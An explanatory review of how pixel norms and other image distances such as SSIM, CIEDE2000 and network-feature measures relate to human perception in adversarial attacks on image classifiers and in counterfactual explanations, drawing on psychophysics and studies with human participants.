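# Perceptual distance measures for attacking and explaining image classifiers

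## What image distances are for and what matching perception means

A perceptual distance is a formula or trained program that takes two images and returns a number, which should be small when the images look similar to a person and large when they look different. Engineers use such measures to judge image compression, for example, which aims to make a file smaller without a visible change to the image. The measures also matter to researchers who attack image classifiers, the programs that sort images into categories such as "cat" or "stop sign", and to those who try to explain the classifiers' decisions. Both groups often look for an image close to a given one that the classifier puts in a different category, and they need to choose a distance to define "close". Most of the work on attacks has used distances that compare pixel values, with no viewer involved.

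### Images, classifiers and distances

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image h pixels high and w pixels wide as a list of h × w intensities, each between 0 and 1. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so each 32 by 32 colour thumbnail in CIFAR-10, a standard research collection, is a list of 3,072 numbers. Every possible thumbnail of this size corresponds to a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions, and nearly all of those points would look like static.

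The classifier takes such a list and returns a number between 0 and 1 for each category. The numbers add up to 1, and the category with the largest number is the label. For neural networks, a computer can also calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower each output. Together, these values are called the gradient, and most searches for a nearby image follow it step by step.

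A distance is also a function, but it takes two images. Mathematicians call a distance a "metric" only if it obeys four rules: it is never negative, it is zero only for identical images, it is the same in both directions, and a detour through a third image is never shorter than the direct route. Zhang, Isola and colleagues warn in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) that people's judgements of similarity may not obey these rules. The second rule is awkward because a faithful measure of what people see should arguably return zero when two files differ in a few pixel values and nobody can see the difference. Research on attacks usually uses the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms, which each reduce the pixel-by-pixel difference between two images to one number.

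### The same term in an attack and in an explanation

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, define an adversarial example by three conditions. Write x for the original image, k for its correct category, x′ for the changed image, C for the classifier's label and D for the distance. Then x′ is an adversarial example if

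C(x) = k, C(x′) ≠ k, and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The classifier labels the original image x correctly but gives the changed image x′ a different label, and the distance between the two images is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget. The perturbation is the difference x′ − x, and the epsilon-ball is the set of all images within distance ε of x.

These conditions don't specify what x′ shows. Without the third, the distance limit, a photograph of a dog that the classifier correctly labels "dog" would count as an adversarial version of a photograph of a cat. The limit therefore substitutes for a person's judgment that x′ still shows a cat. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, include that judgment in the definition by requiring that a "human decision oracle" give both images the same label. They also keep the distance limit.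 But in a traffic light example, they approximate the oracle by assuming that two images within a very small norm distance are the same, so distance again substitutes for human judgment.

To find such an image, a program has to search. Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples in image classifiers, minimised a sum of two terms, which Carlini and Wagner report in this form:

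a · D(x, x′)² + loss(x′).

Here D is the L2 norm, or straight-line distance. The loss is high while the classifier still scores another label above the one the attacker wants. The program repeats the search with different values of the weight a and keeps the closest image that the classifier gives the attacker's label.

Now the explanations. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed to explain an automated decision by describing a nearby case in which it would have gone the other way. Their example is a person whom a lender refused on an income of £30,000 and would have accepted on £45,000. To compute such a case they minimise

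λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the model's output for the changed input, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term is a penalty for missing the desired result. The program raises its weight λ (lambda) and searches again until the output is close enough to the target.

Dividing the second formula by λ gives a penalty plus 1/λ times a distance, which is the attack's formula with a = 1/λ. The two formulas use different penalties and distances, but in both, one term pushes the input towards another answer and the other keeps it near the original. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest label-changing perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", provided the distance function is right. The shared formula does not establish that the two searches coincide for images, because it does not determine what a person can learn from the result.

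Many attacks use a variant in which the distance is a limit. The attacker fixes ε and searches the images within that distance of the original for the one that maximises the classifier's loss. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found these rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The limit determines which images the attacker may use, whereas the distance in the weighted sum determines which successful image counts as best.

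The choice of distance can greatly change the answer, as Wachter and colleagues show in an example without images. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and law school entrance exam score, and asked what would have to change for a student to receive an average prediction. One student had a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. Under plain squared Euclidean distance, the search proposed a grade-point average of 8.4, far beyond any real one, and an exam score of 20.6. They then kept the network, student and question the same but switched to a sum of absolute differences, each divided by a measure of how much that variable usually varies. The new answer left the grade-point average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9.

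### Three senses of "similar to a person"

Matching human perception is a natural goal for an image distance, but an ambiguous one, because images can be similar in different ways. Sharif and colleagues point out that two images may be similar because both contain the colour blue, or because nobody can tell them apart. For attacks and explanations, it helps to keep three senses of similarity separate.

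Gilmer and colleagues call a perturbation *indistinguishable* if a person cannot detect it even when comparing the changed image with the original. They add that detection depends on how long the person looks and whether they have any reason to search for differences, so the term describes the viewing conditions as well as the images. They also looked for a real system whose attackers would need indistinguishable changes, and in 2018 they could not find a convincing one.

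Two images can *look alike* even when anyone can see that they differ. Similarity in this sense is a matter of degree, so a photograph looks more like a slightly blurred copy of itself than a heavily blurred one. It also depends on what the viewer attends to. Zhang and colleagues ask whether a red circle is more similar to a red square or to a blue circle, a question with no right answer.

Finally, two images can *show the same kind of object*, as photographs of two different cats do even if they look little alike. Gilmer and colleagues divide this sense further. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past an automatic copyright filter must keep that particular match watchable, though viewers will tolerate cropping or a large added border. But someone who only needs to get a picture of a cat past a filter can use any cat.

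The senses of "matching perception" can disagree in either direction. A short pen stroke can turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, and the two images then look much alike while showing different digits. Attacks and explanations also have different requirements. An invisible change may suit an attacker, but it makes a counterfactual image useless as an explanation because the person who receives it can't see what changed.

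### How experimenters measure each sense

In psychophysics, the branch of psychology that relates physical signals to what people perceive, the just noticeable difference (JND) is the smallest change that a person detects at a stated rate. Asking people whether they noticed a change gives an unreliable estimate of the JND, because their answers depend partly on how sure they want to be before saying yes. *Two choices good, four choices better*, a paper on measuring depth vision in children, gives this as the reason experimenters prefer forced choice, where a person must pick the only one of several options that contains the signal. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC), guessing is right half the time, so experimenters commonly set the threshold at 75% correct.

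*Precision-based causal inference modulates audiovisual temporal recalibration* includes a brightness experiment that shows the procedure. Participants saw two brief flashes, one at a standard brightness and the other at one of seven levels between 5% and 195% of the standard, and said which was brighter. Each level came up 20 times, for 140 trials in total. The experimenters then fitted a smooth curve to the answers. From this curve one can read the level that people call brighter than the standard at any given rate. The usual rate for a JND is 75%, but these experimenters used 90% because they wanted a flash that was easier to spot.

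An experimenter can vary brightness as a single quantity, but images can differ in thousands of ways, so Zhang and colleagues adapted the JND test. They showed a patch of 64 by 64 pixels for one second, left a gap of a quarter of a second, showed a distorted version for one second, and asked whether the two were the same or different. Each participant judged 160 such pairs, plus 40 pairs that served as checks. Of these, 32 were identical and 8 had heavy noise, which would expose anyone who gave the same reply throughout. This is a looser kind of JND test than the one with flashes, because it measures how often people confuse the two patches in each pair rather than finding a threshold. The measurement is coarse, with only three replies per pair, but it covers 9,600 pairs, so researchers can check whether a distance ranks them from most to least confusable in the same order as people do.

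Zhang and colleagues used another kind of forced choice to measure how alike images look. A person saw an original patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original, taking about three seconds on average. A distance matches that person's judgement if it is smaller for the chosen version. They collected about 484,000 such judgements through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still uses this collection to assess how well a model's internal representations match people's judgements of low-level similarity.

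This experiment and the one with flashes are both called 2AFC, but only the one with flashes has a correct answer, since one flash really is brighter. Which of two distorted patches is closer to the original depends on people's judgment, and Zhang and colleagues concede that participants can consciously choose which aspect of similarity to use. They ran the same-or-different test partly as a check on this, because every question in it has a correct answer. They also kept the patches small so that the meaning of the picture would influence people less. This makes the data better evidence of whether two images look alike, but leaves open whether they show the same kind of object.

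Experimenters can test that last sense by asking people to categorize images. Sharif and colleagues doubted that they would learn much by asking people directly how similar two images are, so they showed the original images to one group and the altered images to others, and asked everyone to pick the best of ten labels. No participant could compare an altered image with its original. If the groups disagree about the label, the images are certainly dissimilar in a way that matters. Agreement is weaker evidence of similarity, because two groups may both say "horse" about images that anyone could tell apart at a glance.

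### The challenge in the Huang survey

Carlini and Wagner acknowledged in 2016 that no distance perfectly measures similarity as people perceive it, and left the search for a good one to future work. A survey by Huang and colleagues, first released in 2018 and revised in 2020, lists the lack of a good measure first among the field's challenges. It reviews 202 papers on checking, attacking and interpreting neural networks. Huang and colleagues want a smaller distance to mean that two images look more alike to a person, which is a matter of degree. But their definition of an adversarial example depends on whether a person would give both images the same label, and a distance could do well by one of these standards and badly by the other.

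Huang and colleagues write that researchers use norms because human perception is hard to measure. That seems only partly right, since Zhang and colleagues gathered hundreds of thousands of judgements from people online. Turning those judgements into a distance may be harder. Zhang and colleagues report that a function they fitted directly to the judgements failed to generalise, despite the amount of data. Huang and colleagues also hold that most techniques do not depend on which distance is used, as long as it can be computed efficiently. If so, researchers could substitute a better distance without changing the rest of a method.

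Their boldest claim is that a network's training relies on one distance while people use another to tell objects apart, and that this mismatch hinders an intuitive explanation of the network's decisions. In support they cite Yosinski and colleagues, who found that gradient-based methods for interpreting networks do not produce images that resemble natural ones. That finding does not show that the distance is the cause. Wachter and colleagues suspect instead that the altered images fall slightly outside the space of real images, and they consider staying inside that space at least as important as staying close to the original image. Moreover, the standard training objective, as they write it, compares the network's output with the correct label and contains no distance between images. Such a distance does enter when a defender trains on adversarial examples or when someone searches for a counterfactual,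 so the claim is more plausible for those cases than for ordinary classifiers.

Huang and colleagues name an alternative, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of two images. They see its heavy computation as a drawback and question whether its gradient has an exact formula. However, Sharif and colleagues describe SSIM as differentiable and used it to steer their attacks.

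## What the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms measure and miss

All four norms depend only on the perturbation x′ − x. For a perturbation v with n values, Carlini and Wagner give the general formula as

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The absolute value bars remove the sign of each difference. The power p controls how much a large difference counts compared with a small one, and the root returns the result to the scale of the pixel values.

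### The four formulas

With p = 1, the formula is the sum |v₁| + … + |vₙ|, so the L1 norm measures the total change, however it is spread. It equals 1 both when a hundred values each change by 0.01 and when a single value changes by 1.

The L2 norm is √(v₁² + … + vₙ²), the straight-line distance between the two images. Squaring shrinks small differences, so the hundred small changes now have a norm of only 0.1, while the single large one still has a norm of 1. The L2 norm can therefore stay small when faint changes are spread over many pixels.

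As p grows, the largest difference dominates the sum, and the limit is the L-infinity norm, max(|v₁|, …, |vₙ|), which measures only that difference. It is 0.01 for the hundred small changes and 1 for the large one. Changing every value by the same amount gives the same norm as changing only one of them by that amount.

L0 is the number of values that differ, regardless of how far each one moves. It is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. The general formula is undefined at p = 0, because its exponent 1/p would be 1/0. L0 is also not a true norm, because doubling a perturbation would double a true norm but leaves the count unchanged. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values has changed, whereas Sharif and colleagues count each value separately, as the example below does.

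Carlini and Wagner report that the first work on adversarial examples used L2, that Goodfellow and colleagues argued that L-infinity was the best choice, and that Papernot and colleagues argued for L0. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (Rony, Granger and colleagues, 2020) cites EAD as an L1 attack. Carlini and Wagner used L0, L2 and L-infinity mainly because most existing attacks and defences did.

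Squared differences have a much longer history. In *Mean Squared Error*, Wang and Bovik (2009) describe mean squared error (MSE) as the dominant measure in signal processing for more than fifty years. MSE is the squared L2 norm of the difference between two images, divided by the number of values, so it ranks pairs of images of the same size exactly as L2 does. It has no settings to choose, takes one multiplication and two additions per value, and is easy to minimise, and its square root is a metric. Wang and Bovik also list convention among its attractions, meaning that engineers use it because earlier results used it.

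### A worked example

The table compares three changes to a 32 by 32 colour image, with its 3,072 values.

| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value rises by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |
| One-pixel black and white stripes move sideways by one pixel | 3,072 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1 |

In the first row, each difference is 8/255, or about 0.0314. L1 is 3,072 times that difference, and L2 is √3,072 (about 55.4) times it. In the second row, three values change by 1, so L2 is √3.

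Slightly brightening a whole picture and adding a single white dot produce changes with almost the same L2 norm. The brightening has an L1 norm 32 times larger than the dot's, but the dot's L-infinity norm is 32 times larger than the brightening's. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an attacker to brighten the picture but not to add the dot, while an L0 budget of 3 allows the dot but not the brightening.

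Shifting the stripes turns every black value white and every white value black, so by all four norms the two images are as far apart as any two images of this size can be. A viewer still sees the same stripes. If the original stripes are instead compared with a blank mid-grey rectangle, where every value is 0.5, the L1, L2 and L-infinity distances halve, with L2 falling to about 27.7, and L0 stays the same. By three of the four norms, the blank rectangle is therefore closer to the original stripes than the shifted stripes are.

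### How the norm shapes an attack

The choice of norm also affects what the adversarial image looks like. For a small perturbation v, the classifier's loss changes by roughly w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, where w is the gradient. The attacker tries to make this sum as large as the limit on v's norm allows.

Under L-infinity, each value can change by up to ε. The best perturbation shifts every value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient, which produces faint static over the whole picture. The fast gradient sign method is an attack that takes one such step. L1 limits the total change across all values, so the best approach is to change the value with the steepest gradient until it reaches 0 or 1, and then go on to the next steepest. The result is a scatter of strong dots. Under L2, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient, so it spreads the change across the picture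 but changes values with steeper gradients more.

Attackers seldom use values of p between 1 and 2. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) report in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that researchers still default to 1, 2 or infinity and often set ε arbitrarily. They attacked nine kinds of classifier on four image collections with p between 1 and 2, in steps of 0.05. To compare the norms fairly, they aimed for budgets that cut each classifier's accuracy to a third of its normal level. They scored each perturbation for sparsity (few pixels change much) and smoothness (blurring the perturbation would alter it little). Values of p from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between the two. This result is a reason to question the default values of p, but it is weaker evidence about what people would notice, because sparsity and smoothness are only stand-ins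 for low visibility.

The strong dots of an L1 attack may be partly avoidable. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) tests L1 attacks with a cap on large local changes, using photographs from ImageNet. The cap brought the adversarial images closer to the originals according to LPIPS and DISTS, two distances that use the internal activations of neural networks. This held even among images where the attack succeeded both with and without the cap. As the paper acknowledges, these measurements do not directly show that people would notice the capped changes less often.

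### Position and sign

Wang and Bovik trace the failures of squared error to assumptions that it shares with every Lp norm. One is that the position of a pixel doesn't matter. Shuffling the pixels of two images in the same way moves the differences around but changes none of them, so every norm stays the same. To show what this assumption misses, Wang and Bovik added noise to a photograph, sorted the pixels of the clean photograph by brightness, and reordered the noisy copy in the same way. The mean squared error was 404 for both pairs, with pixel values from 0 to 255, but the noise looked much worse in the sorted pair.

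The norms also discard the sign of each difference. Wang and Bovik made one copy of an image by adding a constant to every pixel, and another by randomly adding or subtracting that constant at each pixel. The first copy is brighter and the second is grainy, yet both have a mean squared error of 400. Similarly, randomly raising or lowering each value by 8/255 would leave all four numbers in the first row of the table unchanged.

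Their best-known illustration uses a photograph of Einstein. They made six versions of it by separately stretching its contrast, brightening it, adding each of two kinds of noise, compressing it and blurring it, and adjusted them so that the mean squared error was always between 306 and 313. The versions clearly differ in quality. Shifting the photograph slightly to either side gave an error of about 872, though the loss of quality is negligible.

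The norms are still informative for a single kind of distortion, because as it gets stronger, the norm rises and the distortion becomes easier to see. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, a paper on modelling human vision, gives this as the reason even plain Euclidean distance correlates positively with people's opinions of distortion. The norms are less reliable for comparing one kind of change with another.

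### Fine patterns and busy backgrounds

People see some patterns more easily than others at the same contrast. Vision researchers describe a pattern by its spatial frequency, the number of light and dark cycles in one degree of the viewer's field of view, which is about the width of a little finger at arm's length. Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of the lowest contrast a person can detect. It is highest at middle frequencies and falls on both sides. *Quality Index for Stereoscopic Images by Separately Evaluating Adding and Subtracting* uses this formula for it, where ω is the frequency in cycles per degree:

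H(ω) = (0.31 + 0.69ω) · e^(−0.29ω).

The curve peaks at about 3 cycles per degree and drops to about 4% of the peak by 20. On a screen that fits 40 pixels into each degree, the one-pixel stripes have 20 cycles per degree, and the viewer can barely make them out unless their contrast is high. If the viewer moves to half the distance, the stripes have 10 cycles per degree and, by the formula, sensitivity is about nine times as high. The image file doesn't change, so a norm of its pixel values is the same at both distances.

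A busy texture can also hide a change that would be plain on a smooth surface, an effect called masking. In *The spatial area of the normalization pool in early visual processing*, observers needed more contrast to detect a target against a background of 40% contrast than against one of 15%. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* illustrates masking with patches of noise, whose apparent contrast falls as a background of similar texture becomes stronger. Masking depends on this similarity. *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded* shows that a coarse pattern disappears more readily into a coarse background than into a fine one.

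Engineers have turned masking into formulas for the smallest visible change at each point of an image. *Just Noticeable Difference Model for Images with Color Sensitivity* computes the part of this threshold that comes from masking as

0.115 · 16 · c^2.4 / (c² + 26²),

where c measures how much the pixel values vary around that point. On a perfectly uniform surface c is zero, so masking hides nothing. Raising c from 10 to 50 multiplies the threshold by nearly twelve, but doubling it again to 100 adds only a little over half. A norm has no counterpart to c. It charges the same for noise in a clear sky as for noise in foliage.

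Norms also treat all pixels alike, although edges and eye-catching regions matter more to people. Borji (2022) raises this objection in an opinion piece, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* Removing a few important edges can change what a person sees even when the change is small in every norm. This problem concerns recognition more than visibility, so a formula for masking would not be enough to fix it.

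### Colour and CIEDE2000

The norms give red, green and blue equal weight, so a step of 0.1 in blue counts as much as a step of 0.1 in green, though green contributes far more to perceived brightness. The same numerical step can also be more noticeable when applied to one colour than to another.

The CIEDE2000 formula corrects for this. It first converts each colour to CIELAB, a coordinate system with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. It then combines the differences in lightness, colourfulness and hue, with weights that depend on the colours involved. Manufacturers use it to check the colours of displays and printed materials. Rony and colleagues give a rough guide to the results: people cannot see a difference below 1, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance, and see different colours above 10.

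These bands apply to a pair of colours, and an image contains many. To use CIEDE2000 in an attack, Rony and colleagues accumulate the differences between corresponding pixels over the whole image. Colour changes that people barely notice then add less to the distance. But the calculation still goes pixel by pixel, so shuffling the pixels of both images in the same way doesn't change the distance. It also ignores how texture can hide changes, and it still treats the shifted stripes as a change between black and white at every pixel.

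### Is a small norm necessary, and is it sufficient?

Sharif and colleagues divide the question of whether a norm matches perception into two. Take a distance D and a budget ε. A small distance is *necessary* for perceptual similarity if

x′ looks similar to x ⇒ D(x, x′) ≤ ε,

and it is *sufficient* if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε ⇒ x′ looks similar to x.

A small distance may be unnecessary for two images to look alike, or it may be insufficient, and the two failures can occur separately and have different consequences. If it is unnecessary, some images useful to the attacker lie outside the distance budget, and a defender who trains only on images inside the budget leaves the classifier exposed to them. If it is insufficient, the attacker may produce images that people would not accept as the original, and the defender may even train the classifier to keep the old label on a picture that people would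 now label differently.

Small rotations and shifts are the main evidence against necessity. Sharif and colleagues take two examples from earlier work, both 32 by 32 colour images, in which a classifier labelled a slightly moved dog a "cat" and a slightly moved horse a "truck". In each pair, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values differ, the L2 distance is at least 15.83 and the L-infinity distance is at least 0.87. The brightening in the table had an L2 norm of 1.74, about a ninth of that minimum, and an L-infinity norm of 0.03.

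The examples come from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017), which tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height, or 3 pixels for a thumbnail. The researchers tried 31 angles and 5 positions along each axis, and counted a classifier as correct on an image only if it was right for every combination. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93% to 3%. An attacker doesn't need to try many combinations, since the worst of ten random ones reduced accuracy to 20%. Training against L-infinity attacks barely helped, as the accuracy of a classifier trained this way fell from 80% to 6%.

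Moving a picture cuts off its edges and leaves black corners, but this does not seem to account for the errors. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test on images with a black border wide enough that nothing was lost, accuracy on CIFAR-10 still fell from 92% to 7%. A stronger objection is that anyone can see a 30-degree tilt, even though they chose the limits to keep the images visually similar. These images refute necessity in the sense that they look like the originals and show the same objects, but they do not refute it for changes that nobody can detect. A better example of an undetectable change is a much smaller movement, such as the one-pixel shift of the whole image that Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe as invisible in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

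Raising ε until the moved images fit inside the budget does not solve the problem. An L2 budget of 15.83 would also let an attacker change every value by about 0.29, turn 83 black pixels white (enough for a solid 9 by 9 square), or replace many low-contrast photographs with a single colour. A larger budget makes the necessity condition easier to meet but the sufficiency condition harder, and no value of ε seems to satisfy both with these norms.

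Testing whether closeness in a norm is sufficient for visual similarity requires experiments with people, and Sharif and colleagues found that sufficiency also fails at commonly used perturbation budgets. Engstrom and colleagues had assumed that two images are visually similar when they are close enough in some norm. The two positions are compatible, because "close enough" may mean closer than those budgets require.

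### The case for norms

The best argument for norms is that a very small budget may guarantee that nobody can see the change. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is 1/255 of the range. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest binary digit of each value, which changes the value by one step, and they call these changes impossible to see. If they are right, an L-infinity budget of 1/255 is enough to ensure that two images look the same, without a model of human vision.

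The guarantee is harder to get from the other norms. L0 can't provide it, because even the smallest budget that permits any change lets a black pixel become bright. An L2 budget must be below 1.73 just to exclude a white dot on black, and below 0.87 to exclude a mid-grey one. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower thresholds than theirs might be enough, but add that attacks might then find no adversarial examples.

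Researchers often use larger budgets. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which studies models that process images and text together, reports its main attack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Measured by LPIPS, the attack changes an image on average about as much as cropping two pixels and resizing it, and more than ten times as much as resaving it as a high-quality JPEG. Some of the changes are visible on close inspection, and the paper does not claim otherwise. Mucsányi and colleagues defend the usual budgets by arguing that the perturbations are mostly invisible, but they also note that noise can show on clean, uniform surfaces.

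Using the same norm budget, ε, also lets researchers compare a new attack or defence with earlier ones, however well the norm matches perception. A norm is exact and needs no trained network, so two laboratories with the same pair of images will get the same number if they agree on conventions, such as whether values run to 1 or to 255 and whether L0 counts pixels or colour values. To compare L2 results, they also need images of the same size. Brightening every colour value by 8/255 has an L2 norm of 1.74 on a 32 by 32 thumbnail and about 12.2 on a 224 by 224 photograph, while its L-infinity norm is 0.03 on both.

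## What experiments with people found

Sharif and colleagues' experiments with people are the basis for their claim that two images can look different even when the norm of their difference is small. Several other groups have since run their own experiments. The results are hard to compare directly because some groups asked people to name what an image showed, while others asked whether they could see that it had changed.

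### Equally close images that mislead people

In 2018 Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 people in the United States, one study each for L0, L2 and L-infinity. Each participant labelled 25 images and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. One group saw unaltered images. A second group saw ordinary adversarial images, made to fool a classifier but not people. A third group saw images that were about as close to the originals by the same norm but were designed to mislead people too. If closeness in the norm were enough to make images look similar, the third group would do about as well as the first.

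The last three columns of the table give the average share of answers that matched the original label.

| Norm | Images | Distance from original | Unaltered | Ordinary adversarial | Designed to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 4–5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

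The L0 study had 201 participants and used digits of 28 by 28 pixels. The ordinary attack changed an average of about 38 of the 784 pixels. One of the researchers made the misleading digits by hand in a photo editor, watching the classifier's answer and trying to change as few pixels as possible. The hand edits changed about 35 pixels. Participants were nearly as confident about the hand-edited digits (4.19) as about the unaltered ones (4.47), so the edits seem to have turned most of them into clear examples of other digits.

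The other two studies had 99 participants each. For L2, the researchers found no published limit below which changes are invisible, so they chose 6 by trial and error. Participants labelled the ordinary adversarial images at this distance almost as well as the originals, and the difference was not statistically significant. To make the misleading images, the researchers changed only the attack's starting point, using an image at the same L2 distance that had a low SSIM with the original instead of a high one. This reduced participants' accuracy from 89% to 57% and their average confidence from 4.37 to 2.97.

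The L-infinity budget of 0.1, taken from earlier work by Goodfellow and colleagues, was evidently too large, since participants' accuracy fell significantly even on the ordinary adversarial images. It is also about three times the common budget of 8/255, so the study doesn't show what an attack could do within the smaller budget. Participants' confidence on the misleading photographs fell to 3.04, which suggests that many of these photographs, unlike the edited digits, had become hard to recognize.

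Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only two classifiers and two collections of thumbnails, and that other images or budgets might give different results. They also used labels as a proxy for similarity, which doesn't measure, for instance, whether airport staff would notice that a traveller is wearing a disguise. The misleading images show what a norm budget permits in principle, but published attacks may still produce images that nobody would notice, because other constraints also shape their searches.

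### The point at which people notice a change

People may notice a change long before it affects the label they would choose. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, therefore measured just noticeable differences on larger photographs. Of the 32 papers they had surveyed, 27 used pixel norms in attacks. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match perception, and the rest gave no justification.

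In the experiment, participants saw a 299 by 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat. Each press of the right arrow key added one step of a fixed change, and each press of the left arrow key removed one. Participants submitted the image when they thought it was just noticeably different from the original. For changes that the researchers had designed by hand, participants could give up if they still saw no difference after 128 steps.

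Every participant worked through ten kinds of change, or directions, for each photograph. In eight directions, each step moved the selected colour values by 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. These eight differed in how many values they changed (1, 288, 30,603 or all 268,203) and in where those values were. The other two came from the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps within a limit on the total change. The researchers recruited 68 people through Mechanical Turk and kept 42, excluding anyone who responded at the wrong moment in any of four check trials, in which heavy noise suddenly appeared at step 20.

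Suppose that a distance D with a threshold r matched perception exactly. A person would then notice every change when it reached the distance r, whatever its direction. If v is the direction and a is the number of steps at which the person notices it, then

D(x + a·v, x) = r for every v.

The just noticeable images would all lie at the same distance r from the original, as measured by D. The researchers can therefore test a distance measure by checking whether these distances are equal, without knowing r or choosing a budget.

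One comparison rules out every pixel norm as a measure of what people notice. On the cat photograph, one direction changed 288 red values at random places, and another changed the same number around the eyes. After the same number of steps, both perturbations change the same number of values by the same amount, so their norms are equal for any p. But the median participant noticed the change around the eyes at step 37 and the scattered one at step 62. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole sets of answers rather than their averages, gave a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶. Similarly, on the panda, people noticed a change to all three colours of 96 pixels at step 31, but a change to 288 scattered red values only at step 57.5 (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁴).

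People also noticed a change to a large square in the middle of the panda at step 6, but noticed the same change to the whole picture only at step 9.5. No pixel norm can explain this, because changing more pixels never reduces a norm. The researchers suspect that the square's edge made the change easier to notice. All nine of their tests were significant at a level of about 0.001, which they had lowered from 0.01 to account for the number of tests.

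Unlike forced choice, this method lets participants decide how sure to be before they answer, so the absolute thresholds are uncertain. The comparisons between directions are more reliable because the same 42 people judged every direction.

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Popular Imperceptibility Measures in Visual Adversarial Attacks are Far from Human Perception*, analysed the same data further and gave two examples with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. In one, the change affected a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels on the cat. People did not notice it until step 35, but Inception V3, the classifier under attack, labelled the cat a lynx from step 20. The images from steps 20 to 34 fool the classifier without a typical viewer noticing the change, yet they lie far outside the budget. This makes them stronger evidence against necessity than the rotated images of Engstrom and colleagues, whose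 tilt anyone can see. In the other example, which concerns sufficiency, people noticed the fast gradient sign perturbation of the panda at 4/255, half the budget.

These thresholds are far below the changes in the Sharif studies. An L2 distance of 6 on a thumbnail is a root-mean-square difference of about 28 steps out of 255 per colour value, and people still labelled the ordinary adversarial images almost as well as the originals. On the macaw, people noticed the PGD perturbation at about 2 steps. The comparison is rough because the images and tasks differed, but it shows that people can label images correctly even when the changes are much larger than those they can notice.

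### Comparing the alternatives by the same test

To assess how far each distance measure is from the ideal, Sen and colleagues took its value at the point where people noticed each change, then divided the largest of the ten values by the smallest. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. The table shows the ratios based on the median of the participants who noticed the changes.

| Distance | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
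|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Network features (L2) | 512 | 683 | 381 |

Earth mover's distance treats each image as a histogram of pixel values and measures the least movement that would turn one histogram into the other. SSIM is a similarity score, so the researchers subtracted it from 1 to get a distance. The network features are the 2,048 activations in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. (The paper prints 499,559 for L1 on the macaw. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the L1 ratio is 518 times the L2 ratio for the other two photographs, and only 49,559 fits that pattern.)

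The largest ratios are less striking than they look. The factor of 518 is the square root of 268,203, which implies that the L1 and L2 ratios compare a change to the whole picture with a change to a single red value. Participants gave up on about half of the trials with such tiny changes, and the table leaves those trials out. A second calculation, which counts them as infinite distances and uses the first quartile, still gives L2 ratios between 46 and 163. The gaps are smaller in comparisons without single-value changes. Among those that Sen and colleagues tested, the median distance at which people noticed a change differed by a factor of 120 for L1 on the panda, 4.2 for L2 on the macaw and 2.9 for L-infinity on the cat.

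By these ratios, SSIM and network features did much worse than the plain L3 and L-infinity norms. In the 2019 paper, the researchers instead scored each distance by how much its values varied across all the just noticeable images. L3's values varied least but still a good deal, so the researchers present it only as the best approximation among those they tried.

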